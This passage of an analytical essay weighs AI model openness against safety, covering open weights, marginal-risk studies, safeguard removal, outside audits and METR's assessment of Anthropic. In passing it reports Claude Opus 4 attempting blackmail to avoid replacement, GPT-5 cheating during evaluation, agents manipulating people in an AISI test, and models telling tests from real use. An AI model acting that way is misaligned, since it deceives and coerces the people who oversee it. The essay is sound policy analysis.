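Policies should also change when a company's business does, and Meta is the best test of this. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. By July 2026 Meta was offering Muse Spark 1.1 through an API, and it plans to auction extra computing power. It now keeps its strongest models closed and has stopped describing open models as more transparent. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) interprets Meta's remaining open releases as a way to get its models onto hardware that other companies control.

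This is suggestive, but Meta's models also became more capable over the same period, so the security concerns that Wang cites could be genuine. Some decisions fit the commercial explanation badly. OpenAI was still a non-profit with no product to protect when it first withheld GPT-2, although it created a for-profit arm a month later. Anthropic has asked for a law that would punish it for false statements, and it disclosed that Claude Opus 4, in a test, tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Founders' beliefs can also determine a company's business model, since people who think publishing weights is dangerous are unlikely to found a company that gives them away.

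But Anthropic's support for transparency has limits. It didn't send Stanford CRFM a report for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, although OpenAI, Google and Meta did. The index covers much more than safety, and Anthropic may sincerely support transparency about safety while preferring not to let others choose the questions.

The accusation is therefore fair as a description of how companies use the word, but weaker as an account of their motives. Companies seldom claim that a definition covers everything the public should know, but each tends to leave out information that would be expensive for it to share and that other people may need.

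### Whether open models spread power

In *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI. This is an objection to companies that defend open release as good for competition. Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal, and West helps to run the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power.

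They accept that open AI can offer transparency, and that people can reuse it and build on it. But they examine what it takes to make and run a large model, and find that a few companies control much of it:

- Computing power is expensive, and most developers depend on Nvidia's chips and a few cloud providers.
- Companies seldom share their training data, and large ones can afford to buy or collect more.
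- Preparing data and correcting models takes a great deal of human labour, often poorly paid, which a release of weights doesn't provide.
- Meta and Google created the main software frameworks for building models, PyTorch and TensorFlow. When outsiders use these free tools, their work fits more easily into the companies' own systems.

A start-up that adapts a free model may still rent servers from one large company and depend on another for the model's next version. Widder, Whittaker and West add that companies use the language of openness to seek lighter regulation, and that large technology companies benefited in similar ways from earlier open-source software.

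The best reply is that a company gives up some power when it publishes a model's weights, even if it keeps control over making models. It can no longer raise the weights' price or withdraw them from people who already have copies. Meta lists seven services that offer Muse Spark Open through an API, and they have to compete with one another. The model also runs on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, so a small firm that can afford them can avoid the cloud. Chatham House makes a similar argument on the grounds that adapting a model costs much less than creating one.

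Events since 2024 have strengthened this reply. According to Lambert, before two American releases in October 2026, Chinese companies had released more than 20 open-weight models better than the best Western one. Openness evidently helped companies other than the American giants win users. But Alibaba is itself a giant, all these developers need large amounts of computing power, and Meta's licence requires the biggest businesses to negotiate with Meta. Open weights make users less dependent on a particular supplier, but do much less to change who can afford to train the next model.

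### How company policies differ from government rules

A company's policy explains or promotes what the company has decided to do, while a disclosure law is supposed to give people information that the company might prefer to withhold. But neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires AI companies to publish their research, so the decision to tighten publication rules is almost entirely theirs.

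A company can also change its policy whenever it likes. Meta went from promoting open models to closing its best ones in under two years, and outsiders had no way to hold it to the 2024 letter. Meta has since given its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This could restrain Zuckerberg, but Meta doesn't promise in the essay to publish the criteria or the reviews.

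Laws can make voluntary policies binding. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which resembles the company's own 2025 proposal. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about following a safety framework. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code.

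The intended readers differ too. Meta wrote its announcement of Muse Spark Open mostly for people who might build with the model. It gives details of hosting services, hardware and speed, and has three short paragraphs on safety. The EU's technical documentation is for officials, while SB 53's published reports are for everyone. Zuckerberg's August essay proposes that leading laboratories give the US government copies of new models before training has finished. Officials could then examine a model and fix weaknesses in critical systems before the model is released, but the public would learn nothing unless the government or the company published what they found.

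## When does openness conflict with safety?

Openness conflicts with safety when people could download a model, alter it and use it to cause serious harm that they couldn't easily cause otherwise. This is mostly a problem with releasing weights. Test results, safety plans and descriptions of training data rarely give anyone a dangerous ability, though detailed research methods sometimes might. Two studies, from 2024 and 2025, examined risks from hacking and biological weapons and found that open language models added little to them. But models have improved a lot since then, and attackers have begun to use open ones.

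### The argument against releasing capable weights

The argument has seven premises:

1. A capable model, perhaps after someone has modified it, can help people cause severe harm, for example by attacking essential services or making a biological weapon.
2. If the weights are public, some people who want to cause such harm will get them.
3. The developer can't see how people use their copies or cut off those who misuse them.
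4. People can remove the safeguards that the developer built in.
5. The developer can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected.
6. Other defences, such as network security and controls on dangerous materials, won't prevent most of the harm.
7. The expected harm is greater than the benefits of release.

If all seven are true, the developer should keep the weights private, at least until something changes.

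The premise about capability limits the argument to a few models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so a rule that suits the largest may make no sense for the smallest. The EU's systemic-risk rule similarly distinguishes between models by the amount of computation used to train them.

The largest models also need expensive hardware, which keeps many people from running or retraining them. But Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. People without those skills can then download the altered version.

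A company that offers a model through an API can refuse requests, look for signs of abuse and close accounts. Companies that host open models can do some of this too, but nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer. Licences don't solve the problem, because people planning a serious crime have little reason to obey them. Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

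Further training can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, sometimes by accident. A company that trains a model on its own documents may weaken the safeguards without noticing, because standard tests often miss the change. Separate filters that check inputs and outputs are no more secure, since whoever runs the model can turn them off.

When the risk of releasing a model openly is uncertain, a developer has a reason to wait, because it can release the model later but can't undo a release. If someone finds a flaw after the release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

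Developers don't fully control closed models either. People jailbreak them, and their weights can leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did about a week after Meta offered them to selected researchers. The choice is therefore between imperfect control and almost none. Most of the disagreement is about how much an open model adds to existing dangers, how well other defences work and what people would lose if the developer kept it closed.

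### Which premises apply to published information

Some of these premises apply to information as well as weights. A company can't unpublish a research paper, see what its readers do with it or stop a malicious reader from using it. If irreversibility alone justified secrecy, it would count against publishing almost anything.

People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, whereas a safety report has no safeguards to remove. The model can also do much of a user's task, while someone who reads about a training method still has to train a model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al.) puts the computing cost of training a leading model in 2023 at $10–100 million. At that price, published code without weights was mainly useful to large technology companies, governments and well-funded start-ups.

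The cost of training a capable model falls over time. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, but that training an equally capable model would have cost $450,000 by September 2022. Published methods can therefore become more dangerous as computing gets cheaper.

Most disclosures do much less to give someone a dangerous ability than releasing the model itself. A report on how a model did in a biology test might help an attacker choose between models, but it doesn't perform any step of an attack. Researchers who study misuse can usually publish the design and results of their experiments, although they still withhold some details.

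### The origins of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early case for caution in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and freely publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. He expected this to be beneficial in the near term, because more people could use existing technology, but he worried about the last stage of a race to build AI that far surpasses human abilities.

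If all developers have the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks and more groups can compete. Suppose the leader has a finished system but needs six months to build and test its controls. It could take that time and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but with a one-month lead, a less careful rival would overtake it. The leader faces the same problem if the controls make its system a hundred times slower. Openness can therefore make it harder for a developer to pause or accept worse performance in return for safety. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without adequate controls.

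Publishing information can pose a serious risk even if nobody releases any weights, because a paper on training better models can intensify a race between developers. Bostrom still considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" unless it reveals too much else. He also generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance, because competitors who trust one another feel less pressure to neglect safety. Openness about what AI can do has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but might speed up the race. Bostrom's warning is mainly about sharing the technology, and he favours much of what people now ask for in the name of transparency.

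He also argued that a developer could be open early and close later, getting the immediate benefits of openness and avoiding the later risks. But its openness would no longer be a credible promise to share advanced AI. OpenAI and Meta have since published models while keeping their strongest ones closed.

Bostrom called his conclusions tentative, and the opposite effect is also possible. Developers would have less reason to race if they expected to share the benefits of advanced AI no matter who built it first.

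Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 for caution about releasing model weights. They accepted that open source had brought large net benefits in most software and AI development. Publishing ordinary software often helps defenders more than attackers, because many people can look for flaws and distribute fixes. They expected this to be less true of very capable models. Finding out why a model misbehaves takes a lot of time and money, and there may be no simple fix. A flaw in one model can also spread to every product built on it. They concluded that some future models would be too risky to open "at least initially", though they thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet that risky.

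### Marginal risk and the example of cyberattack

The main reply to this argument is that misuse of an open model matters only to the extent that the model adds to the danger. For example, a model that explains how a disease spreads adds little if encyclopedias already explain it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added danger marginal risk and set out six steps for assessing it. They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them.

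The table shows how they assessed one kind of cyberattack, in which hackers use a model to find flaws in software.

| Step | Assessment in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals, small groups or states could search for flaws automatically |
| Assess the existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools, and they need only one usable flaw |
| Assess the existing defences | Organisations have several layers of security, search their own software and pay people who report flaws |
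| Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers successfully using open models for this |
| Consider new defences | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will have the best tools and invest in using them, and better models won't greatly favour attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They added that keeping a model closed might not stop attackers from using it to find flaws, because security staff also search for flaws and a company can't easily tell the two groups apart.

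The 2024 assessment is now out of date on at least one point, because attackers do use open models, though not necessarily to find new flaws. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen noticeably since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented almost all of them.

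This is evidence that open models contribute to attacks, but it doesn't show how much they add. Some attackers would presumably buy resold access if there were no open models, so the number of attacks involving open models overstates their marginal risk. The NCSC's view of security practice also supports the 2024 assessment of defences, at least for organisations that follow good practice. A small clinic with old software may not follow it, and attackers can reach more such targets as attacks get cheaper. Marginal risk can therefore be substantial even if a model doesn't enable any new kind of attack.

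The marginal-risk framework sometimes counts against openness. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to fake sexual images of real people and found considerable marginal risk. People could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, which took much less skill than editing a photograph. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was generally infeasible.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine whether a model should be released, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits. It also doesn't cover unforeseen dangers, which matter more when a release is irreversible. Someone who believes such dangers are likely can accept every finding about known risks and still oppose release.

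### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had often reported how frequently the released version refused dangerous requests, which is useful but doesn't show what an attacker could do after retraining the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might.

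OpenAI's researchers assumed that the attacker had technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained a version that almost never refused requests. They then trained the model to do as well as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't release any of these versions, and the paper describes the training only in general terms.

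The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on three and one point higher on the fourth. Across four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3–5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

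Retraining helped much less in cybersecurity. The researchers used 264 practice challenges in which players break into software to find a hidden piece of text. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, rather than a lack of security knowledge.

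OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model didn't reach the High level in either area. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but wouldn't advance them substantially.

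The study is more informative than a test of refusals because it measures what people could do with the weights. The team retrained gpt-oss but not the other open models, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, which makes the conclusion more cautious. But the specialised datasets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and some results were uncertain by several points. OpenAI was also testing a model that it wanted to release. The public weights make OpenAI's published conclusion easier to check, because a well-funded outsider could run similar tests.

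These results don't show that today's open models are safe. Wallace and colleagues already warned in 2025 that small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

If people can undo safeguards that a developer adds after training, the developer could instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous facts during training. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss. This seems to have made little difference, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction.

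In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mostly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested a more thorough approach. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the text in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second program in the final stage of training to keep flagged documents that seemed harmless.

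The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on these questions, and about as well on unrelated subjects. Next, they tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models given existing safeguards after their original training. Even training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly weakened the added safeguards, but it didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

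However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards worked once they both retrained the model and supplied the passage. They acknowledge that a determined attacker could train the model for longer. They think good data may be harder to get than computing power, since the fairly harmless dataset and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make.

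The models were much weaker than the best open ones, so it's unclear how well filtering works at a larger scale. It also seems to work better against some dangers than others. A specialised fact may appear in only a few documents, which a developer can remove. Filtering is less effective against general tendencies such as abusive language. It would probably also do less to prevent cyberattacks, because hacking depends heavily on programming and problem-solving skills that developers want their models to have.

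Filtering can also conflict with open data. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld their filtered training data as a precaution. If a developer published its data before and after filtering, anyone could compare the two and identify the documents it considered dangerous. Developers of fully open models may therefore need to describe some of what they removed without publishing it.

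Other defences are less developed. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, states that methods for making safeguards resistant to further training are promising but hard to make robust. The report also acknowledges that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

### How far open models trail closed ones

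The gap between open and closed models affects both sides of the argument. If closed models are well ahead, society has some time to prepare before open models offer the same abilities without restrictions. But a new open model is then likely to add less to what people can already do, at least if attackers can get past the safeguards on closed models.

Estimates of how many months open models trail the best closed ones are old. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Epoch AI of about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. O'Brien and colleagues give 6 to 12 months, also from research published in 2024. More recent scores still show a clear gap. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November 2026, against 46 for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro a month earlier. These scores can't be converted directly into months, and the gap in general ability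 may differ from the gap in biology or hacking.

The gap between closed and open models only delays the problem. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, an open model will probably be able to do it later, unless progress stops or the open model's developer prevents it. The delay is valuable only if governments and companies use it to improve their defences.

Comparing each release only with earlier ones can hide how much the danger has grown in total. Suppose developers agree to release a model only if it raises the success rate on a dangerous task by no more than three percentage points over the best existing open model. Ten releases could then raise the rate from 10% to 40% without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this effect, and Tse and colleagues attribute a similar warning to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers therefore need a fixed limit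 on how dangerous a model can be, as well as a limit on how much danger each release adds.

Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. This makes one developer's restraint less effective, but withholding a model may still delay the spread of a dangerous ability if only a few developers can build models with that ability.

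### Do the safety benefits need the newest model?

People who defend open release on safety grounds usually argue that it supports independent research, helps people find flaws sooner and makes power less concentrated. These benefits are real, but they justify releasing the newest and most capable model only if an older or smaller one wouldn't provide them.

Much independent research doesn't need the newest model. O'Brien and colleagues learned something useful about safeguards from models they hadn't tried to make competitive. Repeating an experiment requires a model that doesn't change, and an old one works well for this. Research on how models process language can also begin with small models.

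Some behaviour, though, may appear only in capable models. Tse and colleagues report that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which can make safety tests misleading. Studying this requires a fairly recent model. That is a good reason to give researchers access, but it doesn't by itself require releasing the weights to everyone.

Finding flaws depends more on having the current model. If millions of people use a new chatbot, testing last year's version may miss the problems that affect them. Kapoor and colleagues add that outsiders, including members of groups poorly represented among developers, have often noticed harms that companies missed. Bostrom also values outside scrutiny because developers get frequent evidence of how capable their systems are but much less of how safe they are, so it's easier for them to fool themselves about safety.

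Finding a flaw in a model is less useful after release than before. The developer can warn people and publish a better version, but can't repair existing copies. If the flaw makes the model easier to misuse, announcing it may also help attackers. Outside scrutiny is therefore most useful while the developer can still change the model.

The argument about power depends most clearly on access to recent models. An older model may be enough for a hospital that wants to summarise records on its own computers, or for a group adapting a model to a neglected language. An older model also lets people choose different rules for what it will say, a benefit that Kapoor and colleagues emphasise. But a company competing with OpenAI or Google can't rely on a model two years behind, and the fear that a few companies will monopolise the most powerful AI is about the newest models in particular.

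Openness and safety conflict most sharply over abilities that give people power, because those abilities can often be used to harm others. Bostrom discusses Elon Musk's 2015 argument that the best defence against misuse is to give AI to as many people as possible. He accepts that openness makes a small group less likely to control the future. But even if everyone has the same algorithms, people with more computing power still have an advantage. Widespread access also doesn't ensure a stable balance. If releasing a dangerous organism becomes much easier than protecting against one, giving more people the technology makes everyone less safe.

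Recent open models are also useful to defenders, who can run them on their own machines, adapt them to their own software and avoid depending on a single company. If attackers have a new model, defenders with an older one may not be able to keep up. But this is a stronger argument for giving defenders the model before its public release than for releasing it to both sides at once.

Delaying a model's open release would preserve much of the research benefit and many everyday uses, but would do less for competition. How long the delay should last depends on what people do in the meantime. If nobody fixes vulnerable software or tests the model's biological abilities, the model may be just as dangerous a year later.

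### Public scrutiny as a safeguard

Tse and colleagues tried to combine these considerations in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026. Its advice is voluntary and covers only open models whose abilities in dangerous areas approach or match those of the best models.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers consider four things together: where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. An unacceptable model might therefore become acceptable once hospitals and companies have better defences. Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because release removes most of the developer's control.

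A developer would then place the model in one of three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if people modify the model, so the developer can release the weights with documentation.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as releasing the model in stages or limiting access to approved users.
- Red: the risk is unacceptable, so the developer suspends the release.

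The framework's example of a staged approach is the release of GLM-5.3 by Z.AI, a company that helped write the framework. Because of the risk of harmful uses, Z.AI said, it first let approved security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start without permanently denying the model to everyone else.

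The amount of testing would also depend on how the model compares with closed ones. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuing monitoring. One that matches them would need standard tests, and one well below them only light checks. This is a practical way to use limited resources, but if the best closed models became extremely dangerous, an open model could be well behind them and still be dangerous. The framework partly deals with this by setting fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and asking developers to review their thresholds periodically.

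The zones depend heavily on judgement, because there is no formula for combining the four considerations. A developer that wants to release a model could overestimate society's defences. Published evidence would make such a mistake easier to spot, so developers should release detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data along with the weights. Tse and colleagues also want developers to disclose whether a model uses extended internal reasoning and whether anyone monitors that reasoning or only the final answers. Outsiders can't learn about this monitoring from the weights.

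In the framework, public scrutiny is one way to manage risk. Researchers, regulators and other developers can examine an open model, check the company's claims and report problems. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can help by keeping the documentation with the weights. But Tse and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on people having the skills to find problems and enough coordination to act on them. They also note that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

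Scrutiny protects better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. If researchers find that a medical model gives unsafe advice about children, responsible hospitals can stop using it or correct it. Someone who wants to use the model for an attack won't do either. The framework therefore also recommends giving auditors full access before release, while the developer can still act on their findings.

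The framework leaves out the danger Bostrom emphasised most, that humans might lose control of advanced AI. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this more likely than closed release does, and promise to add the risk if such evidence appears. That is a reasonable standard for a practical guide, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's argument. He worried about how openness would affect developers near the end of a race, and evidence about that might come too late to change their decisions.

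## Can outsiders check a model that is not released?

Outsiders can check an unreleased model. An invited evaluator can also learn things that aren't in the weights, such as how the company tested the model and what its staff know about it. But the developer usually decides who gets access, how much they see and what they may publish. Everyone else has to trust the evaluator's account of evidence they can't see.

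### Ways to check without publishing the model

Many developers test their own models and publish the results. Readers can compare a company's system card or risk report with its safety framework to see whether the company did what it promised, but they can rarely repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations, and that none adequately disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with the test questions. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards, which found that the information in them was often lacking and uneven.

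Under structured access, a developer lets chosen outsiders use or examine a model on certain conditions. A researcher might sign an agreement and receive a version that doesn't refuse requests, permission to fine-tune the model, or the use of a secure computer to study its activations without copying the weights. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need white-box access and describe technical, physical and legal safeguards for providing it. The main safety advantage over open release is that the developer can cut off a researcher who breaks the rules, but the developer can also cut off one whose findings it dislikes.

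Governments test some models before release for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. Officials can draw on classified knowledge of these threats, which most academics and companies don't have. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, but the EU's AI Act lets the Commission, in some circumstances, demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and either evaluate it or appoint experts to do so.

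Government tests can go wrong too. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that agents in a security evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

In a third-party audit, a firm or non-profit checks the developer's claims or conducts its own investigation. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR, a non-profit and one of the best-known evaluators, asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that the test results weren't misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning. This review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. Someone with the model's weights could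 have repeated the review, but not the checklist, which required answers from OpenAI.

Safety testers often have to bypass a model's safeguards, which companies' terms of service often forbid. Testers who do this without an invitation may lose their accounts or, at worst, face a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people who test in good faith, usually on condition that they avoid harming users and report serious flaws to the developer before publishing them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours as a way to bring out information that developers don't disclose. A safe harbour protects testers the developer would never have chosen, but it doesn't give them access, so it doesn't help them check a model with no public version. Whistleblower protections, which the report also recommends, can help with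 unreleased models because employees know about them.

Staged release, as with GPT-2 and GLM-5.3, combines several of these methods. Both releases ended with public weights, but if a company stops at an API, outsiders never get white-box access.

### Comparison with open weights

| Method | Who may check | What they can see | Can the developer refuse or edit? | Can others repeat the check? | Can access end? |
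|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports and frameworks | Any reader | What the developer publishes | Yes, within the law | Rarely | The developer can stop publishing unless a law requires it |
| Structured access | Approved researchers | A special version of the model, sometimes its activations | It can refuse access; the agreement may let it edit | Only people with similar access | Yes |
| Government testing | Officials and their experts | The model, often before release | Yes if testing is voluntary; much less if the law compels it | Rarely | Yes if testing is voluntary |
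| Third-party audits | Invited evaluators | The model, internal records and staff | Often both | Only another team with similar access | Yes |
| Safe harbour | Anyone who follows its rules | The public product | Not if a law provides it | Yes, while the same version is available | Yes, if the developer withdraws the model |
| Staged release | Partners, then more people | More at each stage | Yes, in the early stages | Increasingly | Yes, until the weights are public |
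| Open weights | Anyone with the equipment | The model, but not the company's records | No | Yes | No |

Open weights do best in the last three columns and audits do best on what the evaluator can see, so they suit different questions. Open weights are better for finding out whether a model gives worse medical advice in Portuguese than in English. An auditor needs emails, meeting notes and interviews to find out whether the company delayed a release when its own tests went badly.

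A developer can therefore provide some of the benefits of transparency without publishing the model. An audit can replace a release as a source of information about the company, and is often a better one. But people who distrust the evaluator can check its work better with a released model than with any of the substitutes.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters to outsiders because a company whose models help build their successors could advance faster than regulators expect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October. They studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.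 METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its main calculation, scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

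The internal data made a difference to this estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, but that this argument fails once the unreleased models are included. METR discovered this from the unreleased models' benchmark scores and the dates when most employees got access to them. It didn't need the weights, and according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it never asked to try the models itself.

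Readers can't see most of the evidence that persuaded METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow future progress. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

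Redactions don't always limit readers this much. When asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed what METR had left out of the public version, including details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. None of this material had affected METR's conclusions.

The assessment also let METR check Anthropic's own disclosures. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

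The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic said it based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on its observations of current models, so the filing doesn't show that METR changed the company's mind.

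Anthropic also limited METR's investigation by dropping, partway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, so METR reached no conclusion on that. Readers who trust METR can still learn a great deal from the assessment, but those who don't are left with a benchmark calculation that has a wide range of possible answers, and they can't examine the evidence METR found more convincing.

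### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and weren't an immediate threat to the public. They also said the flaws didn't affect the post-quantum standards set by the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics and should resist attacks by quantum computers.

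The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, explain how they found the weaknesses or give exact dates. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies have good reasons for this secrecy. Security researchers normally report a flaw privately and publish the details once people have had time to fix it, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. If the companies published their methods now, attackers could use them against every organisation that hadn't finished replacing its cryptography. Releasing the models would be worse, because people might use them to find more flaws.

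The disclosure is still useful without the details, since a bank doesn't need to know which algorithm is weak to start moving to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI also signaled how seriously they take the problem by moving up the same switch in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

But the companies' statement doesn't help a bank that can't replace everything at once decide which systems to replace first. Outside cryptographers can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, either. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic disaster was imminent, but that conclusion depends on the companies' word.

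Official statements didn't settle the matter. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two US government notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, it and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The notices don't contradict each other, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile them. Bitcoin owners also didn't learn whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures.

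There has been one check from outside the United States. The Record reported in December 2026, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. This makes it much less likely that the companies exaggerated to advertise their models. But the agency relied on a briefing from the US government, and it hasn't given the public any more evidence.

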